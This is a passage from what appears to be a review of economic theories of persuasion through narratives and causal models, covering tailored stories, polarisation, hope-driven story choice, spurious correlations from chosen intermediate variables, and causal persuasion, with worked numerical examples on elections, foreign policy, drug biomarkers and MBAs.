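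Aina's theorem gives the general condition. A set of target beliefs, one for each possible report, is achievable if and only if the harmonic mean of their movements is no greater than the number of reports. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Since the reciprocal of movement is the best possible fit, the condition is the same as requiring the best fits to add up to at least one:

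| | Prior 0.6, target 0.8 | Prior 0.2, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement after each report | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Harmonic mean (limit: 2) | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Sum of the two best fits (minimum: 1) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Achievable? | Yes | No |

In the successful case, the voter's beliefs no longer average to her prior because she switches between models, as Pat did between his default and the luck story. Under the first model alone, a reported loss would lower her belief to zero, offsetting the rise after a reported win. But when officials report a loss, she adopts the second model instead.

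A voter who starts at 50–50 has no protection. Her belief in either of the two states can at most double, from 50% to 100%, so every target has a best fit of at least 0.5, and the fits of any two targets add up to at least one. The politician can therefore produce any pair of beliefs, including certainty that he won whichever report she sees. More generally, Aina finds that a persuader can produce every possible combination of beliefs exactly when the receiver's lowest prior probability for any state is at least one divided by the number of possible signals. The receiver is therefore easier to manipulate when there are more possible signals.

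The politician can also get around the limit by inventing a result that never happens. Suppose he convinces the 20% voter that officials might annul the election, though they never would. Each of his two models can then give most of its leftover probability to annulment instead of to the result the other model is meant to explain, and the plan that failed now works. Aina proves that adding one such result is always enough to remove the limit.

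### Polarisation, and trust in a shared model

The same pair of stories can move people's beliefs in opposite directions. In Aina's example, one story is that the election system is fair and reports the right winner 99% of the time. The other is that it is rigged, so it nearly always reports a loss if the politician won and otherwise reports at random. Voters who initially put the chance that he won above 33% become surer that he did, whichever result is reported, and voters who start below 33% become surer that he didn't. This can happen even if neither group dislikes the other's conclusion.

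A trusted default model limits the persuader but may not prevent this. Each of his stories must fit the signal it is meant to explain at least as well as the default does, but the default fits badly when a result is surprising, and people with different priors are surprised by different results. Aina applies this to the tobacco and oil companies that disputed research on smoking and the climate. Suppose everyone at first believes that studies are right 99% of the time. A lobby then claims that studies find evidence of a danger only half the time if it is real, and 70% of the time if it is not, because scientists go looking for it. Someone who thinks the danger is 30% likely to be real then sees a study confirming it. That finding had a probability of 30% under the default and 64% under the lobby's model, so she adopts the lobby's model, and her belief that the danger is real falls to 23%.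 Someone who starts at 70% and sees a study that finds no evidence also adopts the lobby's model, and his belief rises to 80%.

Aina shows that, with a default model in place, a persuader who speaks in advance can achieve the same beliefs as one who waits for the result. Without a default model, having to speak first sometimes protects the receiver. In another example, a financial adviser does not know what past returns his clients have in mind. He can get optimistic clients to invest everything by telling them both that success continues and that losses reverse. With pessimistic clients the same two stories backfire, and he would pay to learn what each client has seen. Aina suggests that the amount he would pay is one way to measure the value of microtargeting, the use of personal data to send different messages to different people.

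As real-world evidence, Aina cites surveys reported by Persily and Stewart on the 2020 US presidential election. Donald Trump had warned of fraud for months before the vote. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own votes would be counted accurately grew from 10.9 percentage points before the election to 51.7 afterwards. Republicans also trusted their state's count much less in states Trump narrowly lost than in states he narrowly won, while Democrats' trust hardly differed between the two. Both patterns match the theory's predictions. However, supporters of losing candidates also lost confidence after earlier elections, though by less, and Aina acknowledges that wishful thinking could contribute.

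The theorem applies no matter who supplies the stories, so the voter is no safer if two allied politicians each tell one. It does not predict which stories rivals with opposing aims would tell. *Competing in Tailored Stories*, by Aina and Mojoli, addresses that question.

### Insisting on one coherent story

The politician's plan works only because the voter uses two incompatible models. In *The perils of a coherent narrative*, Ispano (2022) considers a receiver who adopts a single narrative before the news arrives and checks it in two ways. It must be *coherent*, meaning that in each state the probabilities of all possible news add up to one. It must also be *compatible* with what she knows about how often each kind of news occurs. Her beliefs must then average to her prior, so a persuader can no longer make all news look good.

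Surprisingly, this can leave her worse off. For example, an investor might think a project is 40% likely to be good and receive news that is right 80% of the time. The news will be bad 56% of the time. If she understood it, she would invest only after good news and would make the right decision 80% of the time. These numbers follow from Ispano's formulas.

Suppose a persuader wants the investor to invest as often as possible but must tell one story that covers both good and bad news. He chooses a story that makes the more common news, which is bad, favourable: good projects always get bad news first. After bad news, she believes the project is good with probability 0.40 / 0.56, or 71%. After good news, she rules out a good project. She therefore invests only after bad news, which is the opposite of what she should do, and is right only 20% of the time. If she let him tell a separate story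 for each report, she would invest every time and be right 40% of the time.

Coherence does help when news is less reliable. In this example, if the news were right less than 60% of the time, she should never invest, and a coherent story would at least keep her from investing after good news. The damage also depends on her not knowing which news favors investing. Ispano notes that a receiver may refuse any model in which bad news is a better sign than good news. Here that refusal would protect her, because the persuader could then get her to invest only after good news.

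The persuader's ignorance hurts both him and the investor. If he could find out whether the project was good before choosing his story, he would choose one in which the news she was more likely to receive was favourable. She would then invest 80% of the time instead of 56%, and her chance of being right would rise from 20% to 44%.

Ispano draws a parallel with preregistration in research. Making researchers commit to their tests in advance may stop them from always reporting findings in one direction, but it may also lead them to propose very misleading interpretations. Writing down a broker's explanation in advance has the same weakness if the investor uses it only to interpret next year's return, but it protects him if he uses the return to test the explanation.

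### A receiver who knows the persuader's motives

All of these receivers take explanations at face value. Bauch and Foerster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, study a receiver who knows exactly what the persuader wants but does not know how to interpret the data. This receiver has a list of possible models that includes the true one but has no probabilities for them, which economists call *ambiguity*. The persuader knows which model is true.

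In their example, a politician has a public record of two successes and one failure. Each model specifies which outcomes reflect her ability and which were luck. If only the failure counts, a voter should estimate her ability at 1/3, and if only the successes count, at 3/4. She wants his estimate to be somewhat higher than the accurate one, and he knows by how much. He therefore cannot trust a precise claim if she would make it even when it was false. In equilibrium she makes vaguer claims, each covering a range of neighbouring models, and he needs a rule for deciding how to respond. He might pick the model in the range that best fits the record, or the action with the least bad worst case. Under the best-fit rule, she can be completely truthful if she wants to inflate his estimate by no more than 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. If she wants to inflate it by more than 5/24, he learns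 nothing from her.

This kind of sophistication restrains the persuader. Bauch and Foerster compare a receiver who uses the best-fit rule with a naive one whose default is the true model, and prove that the persuader does at least as well against the naive one whichever model is true. But sophistication does not always benefit the receiver, and he cannot tell in advance whether he would rather be sophisticated or naive. In one variant, at least one outcome must reflect ability and the politician wants to inflate the estimate by a little over 5 points. If all three outcomes reflect ability, the accurate estimate is 60%. Her vague claim also covers models that imply 67% and 75%, and the sophisticated voter settles on 75% because that model fits best. She would have led a naive voter to 67%, which both she and the voter would prefer. If the accurate estimate is 50%, the sophisticated voter learns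 the truth and the naive one ends up at 60%.

Bauch and Foerster suspect that competition between persuaders would help a sophisticated receiver, but they leave that for future work.

### Explanations that spread without a persuader

People also get explanations from one another, even when nobody wants to mislead anyone. In *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022) assume that everyone in a network sees the same data, comes up with one interpretation of it, hears other people's and adopts the one that fits the data best.

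They too use an election. Right-leaning voters initially think each candidate has a 50% chance of winning, but that a left-wing victory would have only a 25% chance of being fair. The left-wing candidate then wins, and officials find no evidence of fraud. The correct interpretation is that this happens only when the left has won fairly, which has a fit of 12.5%. A rival interpretation is that a rigged system would never produce evidence of fraud when the left wins. Officials would then find none whether or not the left had won fairly, so this interpretation has a fit of 50%, four times that of the correct one. If enough people talk to one another, somebody will think of the rival interpretation and everyone will eventually adopt it. They will then still think the left-wing victory had only a 25% chance of being fair, as they did before the count.

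Many of these voters interpreted the result correctly at first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use this to distinguish their account from motivated reasoning, in which people would favour the convenient interpretation from the start. They also cite messages on a social network for investors, where users who were optimistic about a company became less optimistic after disappointing earnings but soon returned to their earlier view. The timing fits their theory, but it would look much the same if users gradually forgot the news.

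Talking to others therefore gives the receiver little protection and can make him harder to correct. Someone in a closed group may well have heard the right explanation from outside, but perhaps in only one version. Meanwhile, his group has had time to find the best-fitting version of its view. A vaccine sceptic can know several arguments that vaccines are safe and still have heard a more convincing argument that they are not. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that outside arguments work better before a group has discussed the news than after.

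Anyone who controls who talks to whom can take advantage of this. If a manager mainly wants her staff to agree about a surprising event, such as a colleague's failure to win promotion, she should let everyone speak, because they will settle on the view that there was little to learn from it. If she wants them to change their minds, she should invite many people to argue for the change and exclude anyone likely to explain the event away.

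## Theory: political stories chosen for the hope they offer

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's networks, people settle on whichever interpretation fits the data best, however bleak. Eliaz and Spiegler, in a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*, assume instead that the public prefers the story with the most hopeful message. They defend this assumption for politics in particular, because one voter has almost no influence over policy and so loses almost nothing by believing something pleasant and false. The argument is weaker for someone like Pat, who would lose his own money on a bad fund. In their theory, a public whose members all want the same thing can split between two opposed policies, even when policy makes no difference to the outcome.

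### How a diagram turns correlations into beliefs

The public takes a causal diagram that runs from a policy to an outcome, usually with a third variable somewhere in between or alongside, and fills it in from the historical record. For each variable, it looks up the true probability of that variable given its direct causes in the diagram, and then it multiplies these probabilities together. This is the *Bayesian-network factorisation formula*:

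p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

Here *p* is the true probability in the record, *R* is the diagram, and *p_R* is the resulting belief.

A formula of this kind is always correct if each variable depends on all the earlier ones. For a policy *a*, a third variable *x* and an outcome *y*, for example, the true joint probability is p(a) × p(x | a) × p(y | a, x). A diagram with a missing arrow drops one of those dependences, and its formula is still correct if the two variables really are unrelated once the others are known. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the important information in a diagram is in the arrows it leaves out, because a missing arrow rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for.

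### A foreign-policy example

Eliaz and Spiegler imagine a government that can be hawkish or dovish towards a rival country with a hostile regime. The government's public wants the regime to fall. The regime actually falls half the time, whatever the policy. A third variable, nationalism in the rival country, is strong when the policy was hawkish and the regime survived, and weak in almost every other case.

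Suppose the government has been hawkish 59% of the time, a figure that the theory itself produces. A record of 1,000 episodes would then look like this:

| | Regime fell | Regime survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish policy | 293 (weak nationalism) | 293 (strong nationalism) |
| Dovish policy | 207 (weak nationalism) | 207 (weak nationalism) |

In a *lever story*, policy changes nationalism, which then changes the regime's chances:

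policy → nationalism → regime

To fill in this diagram, the public needs to know how nationalism varies with policy and how often the regime falls at each level of nationalism. Nationalism was weak in all the dovish episodes and in half the hawkish ones. The regime fell in 500 of the 707 episodes with weak nationalism (71%) and in none of the others. So a dovish policy appears to have a 71% chance of bringing the regime down, and a hawkish policy only 50% × 71% = 35%.

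In an *opportunity story*, nationalism is an outside condition that policy cannot affect:

policy → regime ← nationalism

A hawkish policy can now exploit weak nationalism. To estimate each policy's chance of success, the public needs to know how often nationalism is weak overall, and how often the regime falls under each combination of policy and nationalism. Nationalism was weak in 71% of episodes. When it was weak, the regime fell every time under a hawkish policy and half the time under a dovish one. So a hawkish policy appears to have a 71% × 100% = 71% chance of success, and a dovish one 71% × 50% = 35%.

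To calculate the last of these figures, Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the regime would survive dovish episodes with strong nationalism, which almost never happen. If the regime fell in half of those episodes, the dovish policy's figure under the opportunity story would be 50%.

All the correlations are accurate, and yet the two stories lead to opposite conclusions, both wrong. The correct calculation keeps policy in both factors:

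chance of regime change = sum, over weak and strong nationalism, of p(nationalism | policy) × p(regime falls | policy, nationalism)

This gives 50% × 100% + 50% × 0% = 50% for a hawkish policy and 100% × 50% = 50% for a dovish one. The lever story drops policy from the second factor, so it applies the 71% average to dovish episodes. The regime fell in only half of those, and the average is higher because it includes the hawkish episodes. The opportunity story drops policy from the first factor, so it applies the overall 71% chance of weak nationalism to hawkish episodes, although nationalism was weak in only half of those.

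### Choosing a story and a policy together

A *policy* in this theory is the share of the time that the government will be hawkish, written *d*. The public has an ideal policy, 50% in the example, which it would choose if it knew that policy made no difference to the regime. Moving away from the ideal has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance. The public adopts the story and policy that together give the highest value of

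d × p_R(regime falls | hawkish) + (1 − d) × p_R(regime falls | dovish) − k(d − ½)²

where *k* measures how much the public dislikes departing from its ideal. Economists call this quantity *anticipatory utility*, the satisfaction people get now from expecting a good outcome, net of the cost of the policy.

With *k* = 1, the most appealing policy is to be hawkish 68% of the time under the opportunity story and 32% of the time under the lever story. In both cases, the public expects the regime to fall 59% of the time, while the true figure is 50%.

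The historical record also depends on the policies the public has supported, so Eliaz and Spiegler look for an equilibrium. In equilibrium, every story–policy pair that the public holds has the highest anticipatory utility available, and the average of those policies is the hawkish share in the record. If that share is α, the opportunity story gives a hawkish policy a (2 − α)/2 chance of success, and the lever story gives a dovish policy 1/(2 − α). The two pairs are equally attractive when these chances are equal, which means (2 − α)² = 2 and α = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. (The formal statement of this result in the 2018 preprint swaps the labels of the two policies, but the proof has them the right way round.)

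The equilibrium can be read as a public divided at a single moment, or as swings over time in which one story dominates and then the other. Eliaz and Spiegler favor the second reading. With *k* = 1, the hawkish pair would have to dominate about 74% of the time to produce an average of 59%.

The same formulas imply a limit that the preprint's statement leaves out. If *k* is above about 2.06, the two policies lie too close to 50% for any mixture of them to average 59%. The public then settles on the opportunity story alone, with a mildly hawkish policy, and the split disappears. A strong enough attachment to the ideal policy therefore prevents polarisation in this example.

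### Why a story loses force as its policy spreads

Both stories persist because each becomes less attractive as the government follows its advice. The table gives the chance of regime change under each story's favored policy, using Eliaz and Spiegler's formulas:

| Hawkish share of past policy | Opportunity story, hawkish policy | Lever story, dovish policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 56% |
| 59% | 71% | 71% |
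| 80% | 60% | 83% |

Only hawkish episodes produce strong nationalism. When they are rare, nationalism is nearly always weak, and anyone who believes the opportunity story sees frequent opportunities that the government keeps wasting. More hawkish episodes make these opportunities look rarer, and they also make the lever story more appealing. Nationalism is then strong in more of the episodes where the regime survives, so weak nationalism looks like a better sign that the regime will fall, and dovish policy seems to produce weak nationalism.

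A single wrong diagram can have this property without any competition. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example from earlier work by Spiegler, in which a man mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause. A dietary supplement masks the symptom but doesn't affect the disease. When he doesn't take it, the symptom and the disease are correlated, so he concludes that the supplement would help. If he takes it all the time, the symptom and the correlation both disappear, and the supplement looks useless, so he ends up taking it some of the time.

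The true story can also lose its appeal once most people act on it, as Ambuehl and colleagues show with face masks. Suppose people choose between the true belief that masks reduce the spread of Covid-19 and the false belief that they have no effect. If nearly everyone wears a mask, cases are low, and the false belief is attractive because it implies that cases would stay low without the hassle of masks. If hardly anyone wears one, cases are high, and the true belief is attractive because it offers a way to reduce them. On this theory, neither belief can permanently replace the other, and the hassle of wearing a mask affects how many people think masks work.

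### Stories that describe the present correctly

Applied to the actual mix of past policies, the lever story implies the correct overall rate of regime change: 0.59 × 35% + 0.41 × 71% = 50%. The opportunity story implies a rate that is too high: 0.59 × 71% + 0.41 × 35% = 56%. A believer who checked the opportunity story against the record would find that regimes had fallen less often than the story implies.

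Eliaz and Spiegler think the public is less likely to fall for a story that gets the status quo wrong, since people can check it against long experience. They therefore also study the case where all diagrams are *perfect*, meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. The lever story meets this condition, but the opportunity story doesn't, because policy and nationalism both point to the regime and no arrow joins them. A perfect diagram always correctly predicts the result of continuing the historical mix of policies, but it can be badly wrong about the result of changing it.

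In the foreign-policy example, this restriction makes the policy the public supports less hawkish than its ideal on average, instead of more hawkish. With *k* = 1 and the opportunity story excluded, the public spends half its time believing the lever story and supporting a policy that is hawkish 34% of the time. It spends the other half believing that policy makes no difference and supporting its ideal of 50%. The average falls from 59% hawkish to 42%. Requiring accuracy about the present therefore doesn't eliminate false stories, though in this example it leads the public to believe the true one half the time.

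Eliaz and Spiegler's general result on polarisation also assumes perfect diagrams, and it assumes that the available stories are rich enough to make either action look better than it is. In the foreign-policy example, meeting the second assumption would mean adding another variable that behaves like nationalism with the roles of hawkish and dovish policy reversed. Under these assumptions, they prove that the equilibrium contains exactly two policies, one on each side of the ideal.

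To see why agreement cannot last, suppose everyone agreed on a single policy. That policy would be the status quo, so every available story would describe its results correctly. If it differed from the ideal, people could do better by accepting the truth and returning to the ideal, which would give the same expected outcome without the penalty for departing from it. If it was the ideal, a small step away would carry almost no penalty, because the penalty curve is flat at that point. Some story would make that step look worthwhile, and people would take it.

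There are at most two policies because the best story for moving in a given direction is the same at every distance from the status quo. The hope it offers grows in proportion to that distance, while the cost grows at an increasing rate, so hope exceeds cost by the most at only one distance in each direction. Several stories may support the same policy, but a third policy cannot do as well as the other two.

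The proof uses only two facts about the stories: they describe the status quo correctly, and they can make either action look better than it is. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that any theory of distorted beliefs with those features would give the same result. A country split between two opposed policies is therefore no evidence that its voters think in causal diagrams.

Diagrams matter more for explaining which variables appear in successful stories. If narrators can choose almost any third variable, the best one for a lever story takes a particular value whenever the outcome is good or the government has followed the recommended policy. Suppose that good outcomes and the recommended policy each occur half the time, independently. The variable then has that value in 750 of 1,000 episodes, and the outcome is good in 500 of those. That value always accompanies the recommended policy but accompanies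 the alternative only half the time, so the recommended policy seems to succeed 67% of the time and the alternative only 33%. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that this is why imports from China suit a protectionist's story, while industrial exports would better suit a free trade supporter's.

Longer causal chains let a narrator make a false correlation look stronger. Ambuehl and colleagues report a related result about medical research, where salt might affect blood pressure, which in turn might affect how long people live. For normally distributed variables, a chain with one intermediate step can make two unrelated quantities appear to have a correlation of 0.5. With enough well-chosen steps, the apparent correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

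When opportunity stories are allowed too, they offer more hope than lever stories because they can also make the status quo look better than it is. In the case with equal halves, the best opportunity story gives the recommended policy a 75% chance of a good outcome. Eliaz and Spiegler show that when departures from the ideal policy carry little penalty, opportunity stories prevail and support policies near the two extremes. The variable that best supports one extreme in an opportunity story best supports the opposite policy in a lever story.

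### Each story contains evidence against the other

A listener who heard both foreign-policy stories would have the data to refute them. Under the lever story, policy should make no difference once nationalism is known, but the opportunity story shows the listener that when nationalism was weak, the regime fell in all the hawkish episodes and only half the dovish ones. Under the opportunity story, nationalism should be unrelated to policy, but the lever story shows that nationalism was strong in half the hawkish episodes and almost none of the dovish ones.

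Eliaz and Spiegler raise this objection themselves. They accept that the public might react by distrusting all such stories and examining the data more scientifically. But they think it equally natural for people to decide that every story is wrong and keep the one that makes them feel better, especially in politics, where an individual has little at stake. They also note that the conflict would disappear if the stories used different variables. A hawk could talk about nationalism and a dove about the economy without contradicting each other.

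The second reply answers the refutation as stated, but a simpler check would still expose both stories. Anyone who compared how often the regime fell under each policy would find 50% for both, without knowing anything about nationalism. The theory assumes that people never make this comparison and look only at the correlations a narrator mentions. This assumption is more plausible for sanctions, where past cases are few and hard to compare, than for a policy that many cities have tried. So the theory is probably most useful where the direct comparison is hard to make.

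### Hope or fit

Suppose the public in the foreign-policy example chose by fit, and filled in each diagram from a record of 100 episodes in the proportions above. The lever story would make the whole record more than 300 times as probable as the opportunity story would. A diagram with all the arrows, which leads to the correct belief that policy has no effect, would make it over a million times as probable as the lever story would. (These ratios are this report's own application of fit to Eliaz and Spiegler's example.) The public would therefore accept the truth if anyone proposed it, whereas a public that chose by hope would still prefer one of the false stories, despite knowing the same correlations.

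Fit is still not a reliable guide in general, since Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuaders could invent explanations tailored to the particular record. Here the narrators have only a few diagrams to choose from, and the correlations are long-run averages, which contain no chance patterns to exploit. More data of this kind strengthens the case against a wrong diagram if people care about fit, but if they care about hope, it only makes them surer of the probabilities they put into the diagram.

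The theories also disagree about competition. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, when persuaders want opposite things and the receiver is open to any model, their arguments leave him at his prior. In Eliaz and Spiegler's, competing stories move public opinion away from the truth in two directions. People who choose stories for hope also reject some that people who choose for fit could accept. A story in which things will go badly whatever the government does should never become popular, even if it explains the past perfectly. A politician can still frighten voters about what his opponent would do, as the lever story does about hawkish policy, because such a story offers them a way out.

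An ordinary poll cannot easily distinguish between the two theories, because a change in policy alters the record and the promised future at the same time. Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2023), in *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles*, found that Americans often switched during the pandemic between believing that precautions against Covid-19 worked and believing that they did not. Perceived risk and exposure to conflicting information drove the switches. A version of Eliaz and Spiegler's theory in which people differ from one another, calibrated by the researchers, can account for the pattern. This gives the theory some support, since standard theories of learning have trouble explaining repeated switching. But the other theory might also explain it, because conflicting information could change which belief seemed to fit best.

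Opinion could also swing without anyone choosing a belief because it is hopeful. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a theory by Levy and coauthors in which no voter's causal model ever changes. The populists' model omits some relevant variables, so while a mainstream party governs, they come to overestimate the policies they do consider relevant. They then vote in larger numbers and win. Their policies disappoint them, their enthusiasm falls, and the mainstream party returns to power.

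A better test would keep the data fixed and change only what people stand to gain. Researchers could show two groups the same data on masks and the same two stories, but make masks more unpleasant to wear for one group. If people choose by hope, that group should become more likely to believe that masks don't work. If they choose by fit, the discomfort should affect whether they wear masks but not what they believe about the virus. Researchers could also keep what the more hopeful story promises fixed and point out a correlation that contradicts it. People should then abandon the story if they choose by fit and keep it if they choose by hope.

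A third possibility is that people are cautious. Someone who doesn't know which story is true and picks the most hopeful one is in effect judging each policy by its best case. Ambuehl and colleagues report that most subjects in a laboratory test of this assumption judged by the worst case instead. Such caution would matter a great deal in the foreign-policy example, where one of the available stories, the true one, is that policy makes no difference. Under that story the regime has only a 50% chance of falling whatever the government does, so a cautious public that starts at its ideal policy has no reason to leave it.

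## Theory: coalitions, news media and the choice of which facts to mention

Both foreign-policy stories depend on nationalism. Regimes fell equally often under hawkish and dovish policies, so a narrator could link policy to regime collapse only by bringing in a third variable. A large dataset might contain hundreds to choose from, all accurately recorded.

### How much one extra variable can do

Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020), in *Cheating with Models*, work out the largest false correlation that such a choice can produce. One of their examples is a drug company that wants to show that a higher dose helps patients survive for ten years. Nobody can measure that directly in the short run, so the company argues through a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood:

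dose → biomarker → survival

A short trial gives the correlation between dose and biomarker, and past records give the correlation between biomarker and survival. If the variables are normally distributed, the diagram implies

estimated correlation of dose and survival = (correlation of dose and biomarker) × (correlation of biomarker and survival)

Suppose the true correlation between dose and survival is zero. The company wants both correlations on the right to be high, but there is a limit to how high they can both be. The square of a correlation is the share of one variable's variation that the other accounts for. Because dose and survival are unrelated, their shares of the biomarker's variation don't overlap, so the two squares cannot add up to more than 1. The product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares, so the estimated correlation is at most 0.5. The company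 reaches this maximum with a biomarker whose correlation with both dose and survival is 0.71. Such a biomarker might respond to the drug and also reflect how healthy the patient was before treatment.

More intermediate variables raise the limit to 0.65 with two and 0.73 with three. The general formula, for a true correlation *r* and a chain of *n* variables, is

maximum estimated correlation = [cos(arccos(*r*) / (*n* − 1))]ⁿ⁻¹

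The formula can be read geometrically, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and unrelated variables are at right angles. One intermediate variable divides the 90 degrees into two steps of 45, and two divide it into three steps of 30. Small angles have cosines close to 1, so the cosines of many small steps multiply to a high correlation. The method can even reverse the sign of a correlation, making a true −0.5 look like +0.25 with one intermediate variable.

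Real datasets contain variables that come close to the limit. In a World Health Organization database covering hundreds of national statistics, urban population and liver cancer deaths have a correlation of 0.05. Using coal consumption as the intermediate variable raises the estimate to 0.43, and the maximum for any variable is about 0.53. The chain also sounds plausible, since cities might cause cancer by burning coal.

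An audience could check whether the model describes each variable correctly on its own, for instance by comparing the inflation volatility it implies with the actual volatility. A chain always passes this check because it distorts only the relations between variables. Letting an algorithm choose the diagram wouldn't necessarily help. If the analyst has picked the variables that most inflate the correlation, a standard algorithm that allows each variable one direct cause selects the same chain. The near-perfect false correlations depend on the analyst assuming straight-line relationships. If every variable is a yes-or-no answer and both answers are equally common, no chain can make a true correlation of zero look higher than 0.37.

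The obvious defence is to look directly at the two variables of interest. The drug company's audience can eventually do this, so the theory is testable. If companies pick biomarkers opportunistically, the effects they estimate should shrink once survival data are available, and shrink most where they had many biomarkers to choose from.

### Proving a cause with one more fact

The drug company's audience accepts its diagram without asking whether another would explain the same data. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a receiver who does ask. The persuader knows the true diagram and decides which variables to reveal. The receiver then sees exactly how those variables are related, as if from unlimited data, and the persuader proposes a diagram to explain them. A diagram is *consistent* if it implies all the independences in the data and no others. An undemanding receiver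 accepts any consistent diagram, so a bare correlation is enough to convince him that one thing causes another. A demanding receiver accepts a causal claim only if every consistent diagram includes it. (Burkovskaya and Starkov call these receivers naive and sophisticated, but neither type considers the persuader's motives.)

In the main example, people with an MBA earn more, but the degree doesn't raise their pay. Ability and social skills help people both to get an MBA and to earn more. Experience also raises earnings but is unrelated to who gets an MBA. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree raises pay. The correlation alone won't convince a demanding employee, because high earners might be more likely to take the degree. So the school runs a campaign with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!"

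Some illustrative figures, which are not from the paper, show why the campaign works. Call people with ability and social skills talented, and suppose that 80% of those with an MBA are talented, against 20% of the rest. Anyone who is talented or experienced earns a high salary:

| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| MBA | 100 of 100 have high salaries | 80 of 100 have high salaries |
| No MBA | 100 of 100 have high salaries | 20 of 100 have high salaries |

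Overall, 50% of both experienced and inexperienced people have an MBA, so experience and the degree are unrelated. Among high earners, however, 50% of the experienced and 80% of the inexperienced have an MBA. This is because an inexperienced person needed talent to earn that much, and talented people tend to have MBAs.

The employee can now rule out the idea that high earnings lead people to take the degree. If they did, experience would raise earnings, earnings would lead to MBAs, and experienced people would have more MBAs overall. The only diagram of the three variables that fits is

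MBA → earnings ← experience

She concludes that an MBA raises pay. The school has told her nothing false about the data, and her reasoning is correct if only these three variables matter.

The school needed only one extra variable, experience, because experience affects earnings and is unrelated to the degree. Without such a variable, a persuader can use two unrelated causes of the degree that affect earnings only through it, such as a scholarship lottery and the distance to the nearest business school. Together they show that the arrows from these causes run into the degree. Once the employee knows who has an MBA, they don't help her predict earnings any further, so the remaining arrow must run from the degree to earnings. This second method works only if the degree does affect earnings. If neither method is available, the persuader may have to reveal any number of variables, or may be unable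 to succeed.

### Why refuting a cause is harder

Suppose the employer would have to pay for the MBA and wants to talk the employee out of it. He tells her that ability affects both whether people get an MBA and how much they earn. But among equally able people, those with MBAs still earn more, because they tend to have better social skills. She adds ability to her diagram and keeps the arrow from the degree to earnings. To get her to remove that arrow, he would have to reveal every common cause of the degree and earnings. Here that means telling her about social skills too, and in other cases it might mean revealing dozens of variables.

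Burkovskaya and Starkov think this helps explain why many people believe that immigration raises crime, although causal studies they cite find no overall effect. Immigrants tend to settle in cities and in poorer areas. To dispute the link, someone has to account for all such factors, while a believer can point to any correlation that remains. The reverse is true of universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

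It can be easier to replace a false belief with another false one. If the employee had not heard the school's campaign, the employer could tell her about a scholarship lottery, which affects who gets an MBA and is unrelated to earnings. By the same reasoning as before, she would conclude that high earners choose to take MBAs, which is also untrue but would stop her wanting the degree. The lottery would not help him after the campaign, because no diagram of the degree, earnings, experience and the lottery fits all the data. The school would have the same problem if he spoke first. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, by contrast, speaking last is an advantage, because the last persuader can offer a better-fitting model of everything said so far. An experiment could test this difference by giving people the same facts in different orders. Burkovskaya and Starkov say that no research shows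 whether people choose models by fit or by ruling out the alternatives.

However, Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that nobody can persuade a demanding receiver of the reverse of the true causal direction. Whatever variables the persuader reveals or withholds, at least one consistent diagram keeps the true direction, so she never has to accept its opposite. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experience and the degree would be correlated and the school's campaign would fail. She can still mistake a correlation due to common causes for a causal effect, as she does in the example.

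An undemanding receiver has no such guarantee, even if he starts with the right belief. A persuader can refute a mistake elsewhere in his diagram, and Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that the receiver then discards the whole diagram. The persuader can then offer a replacement that reverses the true link.

All of this assumes that receivers never suspect a variable nobody has mentioned. That is a strong assumption about an MBA applicant, since "those people would have done well anyway" is the obvious reply to the campaign. An employee who allowed for hidden common causes would learn from the data on experience only that earnings do not cause MBAs. If she also knew about the lottery, she could work out that a hidden common cause must exist, as Burkovskaya and Starkov acknowledge, and speaking first might no longer be an advantage. They leave such suspicions out of the main theory because a hidden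 cause can explain any data, so a receiver would need a rule for when to suspect one.

They also leave out experiments, which can show that a supposed cause has no effect without identifying any common cause. Their account of the dispute over unions and wages suggests how much this matters. Critics had long argued that high wages attract unions, rather than unions raising wages. In the theory, that claim alone would change nobody's mind. Then the economists John DiNardo and David Lee compared US firms where workers had narrowly voted for a union with firms where they had narrowly voted against, and found no clear difference in outcomes. Chance largely decides such close votes, so it served the same purpose as the scholarship lottery.

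### Crediting success to someone's absence

Politicians can always add one more variable to their stories, namely who is in power. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2025), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, analyse stories that attribute results to the people in government and leave out their policies. If inequality rises under a party that refuses to tax wealth, its rivals can say that keeping it out of office reduces inequality, and then also refuse to tax wealth.

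In their theory, a platform consists of a policy, a coalition of social groups and a story. Its support is the policy's appeal to those groups multiplied by the chance of a good outcome that the story implies. The platform with the most support governs, and the public bases its probabilities on the record of past governments.

Suppose good public services require high taxes, but supporters of both parties find low taxes more appealing. With illustrative figures for the appeal of each policy, their formulas give the following equilibrium:

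| Government | Story about services | Share of the time | Chance of good services implied | Appeal of policy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, high taxes | They depend on taxes | 60% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Party B, low taxes | They depend on outside forces | 20% | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Party A, low taxes | They are good when A governs | 20% | 75% | 4 | 3 |

Services are never good under low taxes. Party B can still promise a 60% chance of good services, because services have been good 60% of the time overall. Party A can promise 75% because it has raised taxes for three-quarters of its time in office, and it can use that reputation even while taxing as little as Party B. Both false stories depend on the periods of high taxes, and each becomes less convincing the longer low taxes last. If the public considered only the true story, taxes would always be high.

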